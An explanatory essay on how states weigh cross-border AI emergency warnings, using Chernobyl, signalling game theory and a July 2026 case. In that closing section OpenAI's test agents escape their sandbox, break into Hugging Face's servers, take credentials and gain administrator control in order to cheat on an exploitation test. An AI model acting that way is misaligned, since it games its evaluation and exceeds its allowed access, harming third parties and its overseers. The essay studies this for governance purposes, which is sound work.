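# Sorting AI emergencies by whether a foreign state can verify the warning and whether it shares the hazard

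## What a warning about an AI emergency is, and two questions to ask of it

An AI emergency is an event involving an AI system that threatens serious harm and requires a fast response. Some emergencies will stay inside one country, but others will cross borders because the same AI systems serve users all over the world. One state may then learn of the danger before another does. A warning is a message from one state, or a firm in it, telling another state that a hazard exists. The receiver then has to decide whether to act on it.

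Warning a foreign government about an AI emergency may be fairly routine between close allies, but it is harder between rivals. If a rival tells a government to disconnect its hospitals from the internet or halt a line of research, the government has good reason to wonder what the rival would gain. How it treats the warning depends largely on whether it can check the sender's claims and whom the hazard can harm.

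### Who knows first

Most warnings would start with a frontier AI developer, a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the United States, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training produces the model's weights, a file of learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the model, so many developers keep the weights of their best models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet.

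Under this arrangement the developer sees a great deal that nobody else sees. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers of monitoring. Automatic filters screen requests and answers as they pass, slower programs re-examine whatever the filters flag, and others periodically go through the accumulated logs. Governments mostly have no equivalent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that when an AI system escapes human oversight, detection relies on the developers' own tests before release and their own monitoring afterwards, with little outside validation. So a government will often learn of a problem when the company tells it, and that can take a while. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident,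 or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The developer's head start has limits. Some developers publish their models' weights, and they can't see what happens when other people download and run them. Automatic monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer also usually can't see the harm that follows an incident, because it happens outside the developer's systems. As Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, this may be so even when the developer catches its model helping someone towards a weapon or discovers that a copy of the weights has left the company. The victim can see the damage but not the model.

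### Incidents, hazards and emergencies

Two public registers of AI failures classify events differently. One belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

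A non-profit group runs the other register, the AI Incident Database. According to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), its editors count both alleged harm and near harm as incidents, and use "issue" for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. Suppose a fraudster clones a voice and a bank clerk stops the victim just before the transfer. The editors would count this as an incident, while on the OECD's wording it looks like a hazard. Near harm counts only if something outside the system averted it. A robot that notices its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, and by the same logic, a model that tried to escape from a laboratory and tripped the laboratory's own alarm might not either.

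Neither register has "emergency" among these basic terms. The OECD's closest term is "AI disaster". According to techUK, a British trade body, the OECD defines a serious hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. An article in Time, *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, proposed defining an emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by AI, that risks severe harm across borders. Under that definition, an emergency can begin before anyone is hurt. Gomez and colleagues use the same idea in their scheme for deciding which incidents need international attention. They give top priority to help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model, whether or not anyone has confirmed harm.

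"Hazard" alone would be much too broad a term for an emergency. The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news stories, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It applied the hazard label to *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation* (2025), a story about an appeal for United Nations limits on AI, even though nobody had to act on the appeal immediately.

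An early warning will tend to concern a hazard, so the receiver may have no damage to inspect. The Incident Database can work without such evidence because, as Atherton and McGregor state, it records public allegations without ruling on each of them. But a minister who receives a warning has to decide, at least provisionally, whether to believe it.

### Can the receiver check it, and whom can it harm?

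The means of checking a claim fall into four grades.

| How the receiver can check the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| By its own observation | Its engineers find the attacking program on their own country's servers. |
| By evidence handed over | The sender describes a flaw in a common piece of software, and the receiver tries it out on its own machines. |
| Only through access the sender controls | A company reports that its unreleased model deceived its testers. Nobody can run that model without the company's permission. |
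| Not at all | The sender gives its word that a thief made no second copy of stolen weights. |

A warning still belongs in the top grade if the receiver finds the proof in its own records only because the sender told it where to look, since the proof comes from machines the sender does not control. Evidence that the sender hands over varies in quality. A software flaw can be confirmed by testing it, but a dishonest sender could fake a log file, so a log is worth much less unless the receiver can match it against its own evidence. The grade also depends on the receiver, because a state with a strong cyber agency can confirm things that a small state has to take on trust. Game theorists use different models for the two ends of this scale, "disclosure games" for evidence that a sender can withhold but not fake and "cheap talk" for claims without evidence.

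The other scale is reach, meaning whom the hazard can harm. There are three possible answers.

- The sender: a faulty AI system is switching off parts of the sender's own power grid. It might still warn a neighbour, so that the neighbour does not mistake the blackout for preparations for war.
- The receiver: criminals are using a model built in the sender's country to rob the receiver's banks.
- Both: a program is copying itself from server to server without regard to borders.

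A sender has a selfish reason to want its warning believed when it has a shared stake, meaning a loss that it would suffer if the receiver failed to protect itself. A hazard can threaten both sides without creating a shared stake, so a common threat does not guarantee that the sender is honest. An infectious disease usually creates one, because an unprotected neighbour can send the infection back. A flaw in software that both countries use may not, because once the sender has repaired its own machines, the receiver's unrepaired ones could be no trouble to it and might even be useful to its spies.

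### One warning, several claims

A warning usually makes several claims, so asking whether the whole warning is verifiable rarely gets a clear answer. The sender claims that something happened, that a particular system or group was behind it, that it is serious to some degree, and that it is still going on or has stopped. Each claim needs its own grade for verifiability, because the receiver may be able to check the first within an hour but never be able to check the last.

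It is especially easy to know that an event has happened without knowing what part AI played in it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Anyone could see that systems had failed. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay by a humanitarian emergency worker, uses that outage to show how an AI emergency might first appear. It argues that the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, and that AI's role might become clear only later, if at all.

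Attribution, or establishing who or what caused an incident, can require separate answers about who built a system and who used it. The Incident Database lists the developer and the deployer separately, and in a hostile operation they may be in different countries. A receiver might find good evidence that an attacker used a certain company's model but no evidence of who the attacker was.

The state that receives a warning sometimes knows more than the sender about how serious the emergency is. If the harm is occurring on its territory, its hospitals and banks can measure it, while the developer that raised the alarm has to guess.

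### Chernobyl, April 1986

The Chernobyl disaster involved no AI, but it is a useful test case because the record is long and most of the facts are now public. Reactor 4 of the nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. Moscow had still made no announcement on Monday morning, when a routine check at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, found radioactivity on the soles of a safety engineer's shoes.

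The Swedes at first suspected their own facilities. According to a timeline from Laka, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, Forsmark's managers looked for a leak in their three reactors and ordered an evacuation four hours after the alarm. About 700 people left. Another Swedish nuclear company thought one of its laboratories was to blame.

Five employees of the Swedish nuclear inspectorate had an hour to find the cause. One of them, Frigyes Reisch, later described their reasoning in Nuclear Engineering International. They learned by telephone that other Swedish nuclear sites, to the west of Forsmark, were also contaminated, but at lower levels. The wind was from the east. A Stockholm laboratory found no cobalt in the fallout, which meant that the damaged fuel had not had stainless-steel cladding and so had not come from a ship's reactor. Separate analysis for Forsmark ruled out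 a weapons test. The group concluded that a major reactor accident had happened somewhere east of the Baltic Sea. Reisch recalls that the conclusion was hard to reach, partly because Swedish politicians had only ever debated the harm Swedish reactors might do to neighbouring countries.

According to the website Swedes in the States, Soviet officials told Swedish diplomats that there had been no accident. They changed their answer after Sweden presented its evidence and said it would file an alert with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Soviet Union confirmed the accident late that night, the Kyiv Post reports.

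So Sweden could observe the release for itself, and its measurements disproved the denial. The same measurements showed the type of reactor and the direction of the source, but not which power station it was. Sweden could check only part of the claim about severity. It could measure the fallout on its own soil, but it had to rely on Soviet figures for the toll in the Soviet Union. *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports the toll that Soviet officials gave in August as 31 dead and 135,000 evacuated. It was even harder to judge from abroad whether the danger was over, because the release went on for about ten days and monitors in Sweden could record only what the wind carried to them.

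Establishing the cause of the Chernobyl accident took years. In August 1986 Soviet scientists presented their account to an IAEA meeting in Vienna. They conceded one design flaw, which was that the reactor's power tended to surge when steam bubbles formed in the core, and heavily blamed operators who had broken the rules. *Soviets Assess Cause of Chernobyl Accident* (Physics Today, 1986) called the report "very frank". The IAEA's safety advisers found the explanation plausible and did not try to develop others.

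The advisers revised their account in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992). When the emergency shutdown rods dropped from their highest position, they first raised the reaction rate at the bottom of the core. Soviet engineers had known about this defect since 1983, from tests at another plant, but the delegation in Vienna had not mentioned it. The delegation had also accused the operators of breaking a ban on running the reactor at low power, a ban that did not exist. The advisers still faulted the plant's safety culture, and they said nobody may ever know for certain whether the rods were the final trigger.

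Outsiders worked out the control rods' role partly from Soviet data. The Soviet delegation had handed over figures on the rods' positions and the distribution of power just before the explosion. When some analysts put these figures into their own models, they struggled to reproduce the published power surge from steam bubbles alone, so they looked for a second mechanism. The idea that the rods had added to the surge seems to have appeared first in Western analyses, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. In August 1986, outsiders could check the cause only through the information the Soviet side chose to bring, but some of that information was good enough to test the rest.

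The accident reached both sides and harmed the sender more. Most of the radioactive material stayed in the Soviet Union, according to an IAEA account. But the two sides had very little shared stake. Keeping Swedish cattle indoors that week would not have changed anyone's exposure in Ukraine, so Moscow had no reason to warn Swedish farmers for the sake of its own safety. Later that year, governments drew up a treaty that obliges its members to give notice of nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border.

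## What game theory predicts for each kind of warning

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. It can help explain Moscow's silence after the Chernobyl explosion, and it gives some idea of when a government would send a warning and when a rival would believe it. Economists developed most of the relevant models around 1980 to study salesmen, job applicants and company managers. A few recent models deal with warnings between AI rivals.

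In all of these models, a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, the receiver chooses an action, and the action affects both. Modellers look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own.

### Cheap talk

Cheap talk takes no resources to send and binds nobody, and nobody can check it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a sensible receiver need not ignore it, even though a liar can send the same message as an honest sender. The receiver may act on the message, and if a misled receiver would do something that also hurts the sender, even a ruthless sender has a reason to tell the truth.

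Their example is a job applicant called Sally. A firm has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low. If she would be bored or overwhelmed in the wrong job, she will tell the firm how able she is, and the firm can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and the firm can't easily monitor her performance, she will want that job whatever her ability. She will then claim high ability even if hers is low, so the firm learns nothing from her claim.

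Two governments discussing a hazard will often be somewhere between these extremes. They agree that a worse hazard calls for a stronger response, but disagree about how strong. Crawford and Sobel analysed this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the best-known version of their model, the sender knows a number t between 0 and 1, which can stand for the severity of a hazard. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. It chooses a response, also a number, and wants it to equal t. The sender wants the response to equal t + b, where b is the sender's bias and is known to both sides. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the response and its own ideal.

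A receiver can't trust a precise number from a sender with a positive bias b. If the receiver took every reported number at face value, the sender would add b to the truth. If the receiver learned to subtract b, the sender would add 2b, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this rules out communication only if messages have to be precise. Suppose instead that the receiver will believe only a few messages, such as "minor", "serious" or "grave". The sender might like the receiver to think the hazard is slightly worse than it is, but the next word up could exaggerate it so much that the sender prefers to tell the truth.

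Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals t lies in. The receiver, knowing only the interval, responds with its midpoint. A sender whose t falls on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, so its ideal response, t + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, show that this condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one before it. Crawford and Sobel's proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* without changing the theorem.

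The number of possible messages follows from this. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ, the lengths must add up to 1:

Nℓ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The first interval must have positive length, so 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1. The largest whole number N that satisfies this is the maximum number of messages the receiver can tell apart.

If b = 1/20, the sender wants a response one-twentieth of the scale stronger than the receiver would choose. Three messages are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is below 1, but four would give 2 × 4 × 3 × 1/20 = 1.2. With three messages, the first interval has length (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.133, and each later interval is 0.2 longer than the one before.

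| Message | True severity | Receiver's response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Serious | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| Grave | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

A sender that knows the severity is 0.3 would ideally like a response of 0.35. "Serious" produces a response of 0.3 and "grave" produces 0.733, so the sender chooses "serious". By a formula in Jain and Roy's paper, the three words cut the average squared error in the receiver's response from 0.083 with no information to 0.016.

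The words are least informative at the top of the scale, where "grave" covers more than half of all possible severities, because the receiver expects the sender to exaggerate. If the sender instead wants to play a hazard down (b = −1/20), the same intervals appear in reverse order, with cut-points at 0.533 and 0.867. A government embarrassed by an accident on its own soil would therefore be vague about small events and more precise about the worst ones.

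The number of distinct messages the sender can use falls as the bias, b, grows. Four messages require b below 1/24, three require b below 1/12, and two require b below 1/4. When b is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible, which means the receiver ignores the message because the sender would say the same thing whatever the truth.

The conflict of interest between two governments can vary by subject. Jain and Roy study a company in which the conflict between a regional manager and headquarters depends on demand for the product. In one of their examples, the manager can credibly communicate five distinctions about local conditions after news of weak demand, but none after news of strong demand. Rival states may likewise be able to communicate in some detail about a hazard that doesn't affect their rivalry, but not credibly about one that does.

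Babbling is also possible when the bias is small. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make messages informative, and the receiver is then right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd where the two sides share a language and neither has much reason to deceive the other. People start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) give a more formal argument, using a model where a sender with a higher t never sends a lower message. They show that, under a standard condition, the two sides settle on an informative equilibrium if each keeps adjusting to the other's last strategy. Still, two governments that have spent years dismissing each other's statements could keep babbling for a while, and they would have little time to adjust in an emergency.

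The limit of 1/4 holds for a single message sent over a reliable channel. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that if messages sometimes go astray, some communication is possible for any bias below 1/2. The paper traces the idea to an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the pigeon got lost or was never sent, so silence reveals less. An impartial mediator could produce the same effect without an unreliable crisis hotline by deciding at random whether to pass a message on.

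All these results assume that both sides act on calculation alone. Farrell and Rabin note that real people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests. This may not apply to foreign ministries.

### A yes/no warning

For many warnings, the question is whether the hazard is real, which is simpler than how severe it is. The receiver either takes precautions or does nothing. The following game uses invented numbers to illustrate this.

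The sender knows whether the hazard is real. It can warn or stay silent. Precautions, if the receiver takes them, work perfectly. Two numbers describe the sender's interests:

- s is what the sender loses if the hazard strikes an unprotected receiver. This is its shared stake.
- k is what the sender pays whenever the receiver takes precautions, whether or not the hazard is real.

The cost k might be lost sales, if the receiver's precaution is to block an AI product from the sender's country, or the embarrassment of admitting a failure. k is negative if the sender gains from the precautions, for example because the receiver pauses a research programme that the sender wants to overtake.

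Suppose the receiver believes warnings, and so takes precautions if it hears one and not otherwise. When the hazard is real, warning costs the sender k and silence costs it s, so it warns if k is no greater than s. When there is no hazard, a false alarm costs k and silence costs nothing, so it refrains from false alarms if k is at least zero. Honest warnings therefore need

0 ≤ k ≤ s

The table shows what the sender ends up with in three cases, as long as the receiver believes it.

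| | s = 10, k = 3 | s = 10, k = −2 | s = 1, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard real, sender warns | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| Hazard real, sender silent | −10 | −10 | −1 |
| No hazard, sender warns | −3 | +2 | −3 |
| No hazard, sender silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sender's best policy | Warn only if the hazard is real | Always warn | Never warn |

With s = 10 and k = 3, the sender warns exactly when it should, so the receiver can believe the warning without evidence. Sally can likewise be believed when the wrong job would make her miserable.

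With k = −2, the sender does better by raising the alarm every time. The receiver can work this out, so it ignores the alarm. When a real hazard comes, the sender loses 10 and can do nothing about it. A sender with a large shared stake is therefore credible only if it also has nothing to gain from a false alarm.

With s = 1 and k = 3, the sender would lose more than it gained by giving a true warning. It keeps quiet whether or not the hazard is real, so the receiver learns nothing from its silence.

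Suppose that taking precautions means a loss of c for the receiver but prevents a loss of L if the hazard is real. The receiver should act if, after hearing the message, it puts the probability of the hazard at c/L or higher. If L is 50 and c is 5, that threshold is 10%. For a receiver that starts at 2%, a warning from a sender that is certainly honest raises the probability to 100% and the receiver acts, while a warning from a sender that always warns leaves it at 2% and the receiver does nothing.

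In practice the receiver will rarely know k. It may think the sender is probably honest but has some probability x of being the kind that always raises the alarm. By Bayes' rule, a warning then brings the probability of the hazard to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98x), which reaches 10% only if x is below about 18%. So when a hazard is rare, a fairly modest suspicion of the sender is enough to make the receiver ignore a true warning. The sender may be able to solve this by asking for less. If the proposed precautions reduce the receiver's payoff by 2 instead of 5, the receiver needs only a 4% chance of the hazard to act, and it will act even if it thinks there is about a 49% chance that the sender always raises the alarm.

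The condition for honesty doesn't include the damage that the hazard does directly to the sender. Suppose the sender would lose 1,000 on its own territory whatever the receiver did. It would suffer that loss whether or not it warned, so the loss cancels out. Its only reason to warn is the further loss it would suffer if the receiver were left unprotected. A hazard can therefore cross a border without creating a shared stake. At Chernobyl, s was close to zero, and k was positive because admitting the accident was embarrassing.

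A sender can also have a shared stake in a hazard that stays within its borders. If a neighbour might mistake a blackout for preparations for war, s includes the harm from whatever the neighbour might do in alarm. Allies and close trading partners have some shared stake in most hazards, since the receiver's losses fall partly on the sender. Governments can also increase s by agreement. A treaty duty to notify gives a sender more to lose by staying silent, provided that others will eventually discover the silence and the sender will face consequences when they do.

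### Evidence the sender can withhold but not fake

Economists use disclosure games to study claims that come with proof. Two papers from 1981 gave an optimistic account of how these games turn out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least six", but may not lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards and claim on a guarantee.

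A seller whose box holds 100 apples, the most it can hold, will say so on the label, so buyers can assume that an unlabelled box holds 99 at most. A seller with 99 will then label the box too, as will one with 98, and so on until only empty boxes are unlabelled. By the same logic, buyers can read "at least six" as exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers end up disclosing the exact number because buyers assume the worst about anything left unsaid.

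In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) found the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", or assuming that the salesman would withhold only very unfavourable information. He says the result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when information is missing.

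The effect of evidence on a warning depends on what the sender wants the receiver to do. In cheap talk, nobody believes a sender that gains from the receiver's precautions (k = −2). If that sender has to show proof, it can do so when the hazard is real but not otherwise, so the receiver can safely act on its evidence. Even a hostile rival can then be a useful source. If a hostile intelligence agency describes a flaw in a hospital's software and the hospital's engineers can reproduce it, they don't need to know why the agency told them.

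Evidence helps much less when the sender would rather the receiver did nothing, as with the sender with s = 1 and k = 3, because that sender withholds its proof of the hazard. Unravelling would force it to disclose only if the receiver treated silence as a sign of danger, as Grossman's buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty. That makes sense only if a sender with nothing to hide could easily prove that all was well. A factory can sometimes do so by letting inspectors take readings, but a government would find it much harder to prove that none of its country's AI companies has lost control of a model.

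Those who have proof may also stay silent, because Grossman's and Milgrom's conditions often fail. One reason is that disclosure can be expensive, and Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that only those with sufficiently good news will then disclose. In the apple example, suppose that labelling a box costs the seller the price of 10 apples, and that every quantity between 0 and 100 is equally likely. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave their boxes unlabelled. Buyers pay the price of 10 apples for an unlabelled box, because those boxes hold 10 on average. A seller with exactly 20 apples gets the same either way, since the price of 20 apples minus the cost of the label is also the price of 10.

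The other reason is that the receiver may not know whether the sender has anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not affect their firms' future earnings. If investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, a manager with a bad one can pass for a manager without one. Suppose that one apple seller in four has never counted the apples. Any seller who has counted fewer than about 33 will then say nothing, and buyers will pay for about 33, because an unlabelled box could also have come from a seller who never counted. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, remarked that most existing models still predicted full disclosure wherever credible announcements were feasible.

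Both obstacles seem likely to be common in AI emergencies. Handing over evidence can harm the sender, because it may reveal how an intelligence agency obtained it or give the reader instructions for an attack. The receiver also has good reason to doubt that a silent government knows of any danger. A rival that says nothing may be hiding a dangerous system, but it's also possible that its companies haven't noticed the danger or that there is none. A receiver that assumed the worst whenever a rival was silent would be taking precautions constantly.

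### When lying has a price

Between claims that nobody can check and evidence that nobody can fake, there are claims that a receiver can check some of the time. Suppose a sender would gain G from a successful false alarm. The receiver catches a false alarm with probability q. If it does, the sender loses the gain and pays a penalty F. On average a false alarm then brings the sender (1 − q)G − qF. Honesty pays at least as well if this is zero or less, which means

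q ≥ G/(G + F)

With G = 2 and F = 6, the result is 2/8, so the receiver needs to catch a quarter of false alarms. The sender with k = −2, whose unsupported warnings were worthless, also has G = 2, so the same detection rate would be enough to deter it from sending false alarms. A penalty of 18 would lower the required rate to one in ten, while with no penalty the receiver would have to catch every false alarm.

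The formula assumes that exposure comes early enough to cancel the sender's gain, which may not happen in an emergency. If the receiver shuts down a laboratory for a month before it learns that the alarm was false, the sender keeps G. The expected value of a false alarm is then G − qF, so the sender has an incentive to be honest only if q is at least G/F, which is a third in the same example. If F is smaller than G, no amount of checking can remove the incentive to lie. No court fines governments for false alarms, so F would mostly consist of lost trust and any retaliation by the receiver. A government that expects to send many more warnings has more trust to lose than one that expects this to be its last.

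*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a cost of lying to the Crawford–Sobel model, which rises at an increasing rate with the size of the lie. This cost can come from random audits, the work of forging convincing evidence such as a log file, or the dislike of lying that experiments suggest many people have. When the cost is zero, the result is ordinary cheap talk, and as it becomes very large, the sender comes close to telling the truth. If the sender may also stay silent or be vague, the model covers disclosure games as well.

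At intermediate lying costs, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts what it hears. The receiver isn't systematically fooled, but the sender can't stop exaggerating, because the receiver would discount a plain statement too and underestimate the problem. Kartik's example is a stock analyst who tends to inflate recommendations for companies that do business with the analyst's employer. Official warnings could become inflated in the same way. If every incident is called "severe", the other side may treat a ministry's honest report of a moderate one as trivial. Kartik also finds that senders with the most extreme news bunch together on the highest messages, however large the lying cost. An alert scale with a top level will therefore tend to group very bad events with catastrophic ones.

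A sender that can't prove its claim may instead do something expensive to show that it means it. This is a costly signal. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on a promise or threat. CSET applies four kinds to AI:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break.
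- Sunk costs are built in from the start, as with a licensing requirement for algorithms.
- Installment costs fall due later, as with continuing checks on how data centres use their chips.
- Reducible costs are paid up front, but the signaller can recover them over time, as with investment in AI models that are easier to interpret.

CSET is mainly concerned with intentions, whereas a warning is a claim of fact. A president who gives a warning in public partly ties their hands, because a false alarm would hurt them later. But the yes/no game suggests a more direct method, in which the sender with s = 10 and k = −2 accompanies each warning with a self-imposed loss, such as shutting down one of its own popular AI services for a week. If the hazard is real, being believed takes the sender from −10 to +2, so it would accept a loss of up to 12 to be believed. If there is no hazard, a successful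 false alarm gains it only 2. Any loss between 2 and 12 therefore shows that the warning is genuine, and the receiver can act on it without seeing any evidence.

This works only because the sender has a shared stake. If s is zero, the sender gains 2 from being believed whether the warning is true or false. The signal would then have to harm a liar more than an honest sender. Disconnecting one's own hospitals before advising a rival to disconnect theirs might qualify, because a sender that really faced the same attack would want to do it anyway.

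### Verifiability against shared stake

Cheap-talk theory applies to every warning that the receiver can't check, whoever sends it. It predicts that such a warning will convey information only if the two sides' interests at least partly coincide. If they don't, the theory predicts babbling or silence.

Verifiability mainly protects against false alarms. It does little to stop a sender from staying silent, because a sender that would rather the receiver did nothing has no reason to hand over evidence or open its laboratories. The grid below has a row for each of the four grades of verifiability and columns for the sender's interests. The first two columns distinguish senders by whether their stake in the shared hazard outweighs what they would lose by warning. The third is for a sender that would benefit from a false alarm, however large its shared stake. A warning that makes several claims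 can fall in several rows.

| How the receiver can check | Shared stake covers the cost of warning (0 ≤ k ≤ s) | Shared stake is too small (k > s) | Sender gains from the receiver's precautions (k < 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By its own observation (neither theory needed) | The warning saves the receiver time, and it can confirm the rest. | No warning comes. The receiver has to find the hazard itself, as Sweden did in 1986. | The receiver checks before acting, if it has time. False alarms fail. |
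| By evidence handed over (disclosure game) | The sender shows its proof unless doing so costs too much, and the receiver acts. | The sender withholds its proof. Silence gives it away only if it could easily have proved that all was well and the receiver knows that it knows. | The sender shows proof when it has some, and the receiver can act on it despite the motive. |
| Only through access the sender controls (between the two theories) | The receiver can believe the warning, and access adds detail. | The sender gives neither warning nor access. | The receiver should believe the warning only if access lets it catch false alarms often enough, at a rate of at least G/(G + F). |
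| Not at all (cheap talk) | The receiver can believe the warning, though perhaps only in broad terms such as "serious" or "grave". | No warning comes, and silence tells the receiver nothing. | The receiver ignores the warning, unless the sender backs it with a costly signal. |

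## AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its internal systems were broken into by several hundred AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. They escaped the isolated environment where the test was running and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a group of outside reviewers all published accounts in the following weeks, and readers can use these to work out what an outsider could have checked at each stage.

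### Who knew what, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through its monitoring software. The last hostile action it recovered dates from Monday 13 July, and it disclosed the intrusion publicly that Thursday. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported that an attacker had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that its public models and software packages were clean. It had told law enforcement. It was confident that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model was responsible. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted, freely downloadable one. Both guesses were wrong, as was their implication that the attacker was human.

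OpenAI didn't know who the attacker was either. OpenAI says in its late-August technical report that it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attacker had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's own network, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them, and its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

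OpenAI had also failed to grasp earlier signs of trouble. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test, but the staff on call said the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. It now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

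Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), gives a total of about 17,600 hostile actions. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them failed. By OpenAI's count, the successful ones let the agents run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and download four private code repositories.

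The accounts differ on some dates, but the differences don't affect who knew first. OpenAI says its agents reached the internet on 8 July, while Hugging Face's timeline starts on 9 July with the first action it could recover. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and were active there for about two and a half days. The Decoder says all 17,600 actions took place in that period, although Hugging Face counted them from 9 July. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reports that an agent was in the system for two and a half days before the attack, apparently mistaking the length of the intrusion for a delay before it. OpenAI's own dates also shifted. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, dates OpenAI's enquiry as a customer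 to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does.

### Grading the claims

Hugging Face could verify for itself that someone had broken in and that an AI system was carrying out the attack. It had more than 17,000 logged events, and during its response it recovered some of the agents' own logs from another machine they had taken over. It needed AI to analyze these records. Commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's, refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A government with similar logs but no such model might be unable to interpret them in time.

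It took longer to establish how much damage the agents had done. The first disclosure mentioned limited access to data and credentials. By late August it was clear that the agents had gained administrator-level control of part of Hugging Face's computing infrastructure and had altered a private code repository, though none of their changes reached a released product. Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the agents may still have had the access to send out an unauthorised package, even though none went out.

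Attributing the attack required OpenAI's records. The server name in Hugging Face's data was a useful clue but weak proof, since an intruder can route an attack through somebody else's machines. The question was settled when the credentials OpenAI had found matched the ones Hugging Face had lost. OpenAI handed this evidence over, and it was good evidence because Hugging Face could check it against its own records. Only OpenAI could identify the models involved. They were the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model.

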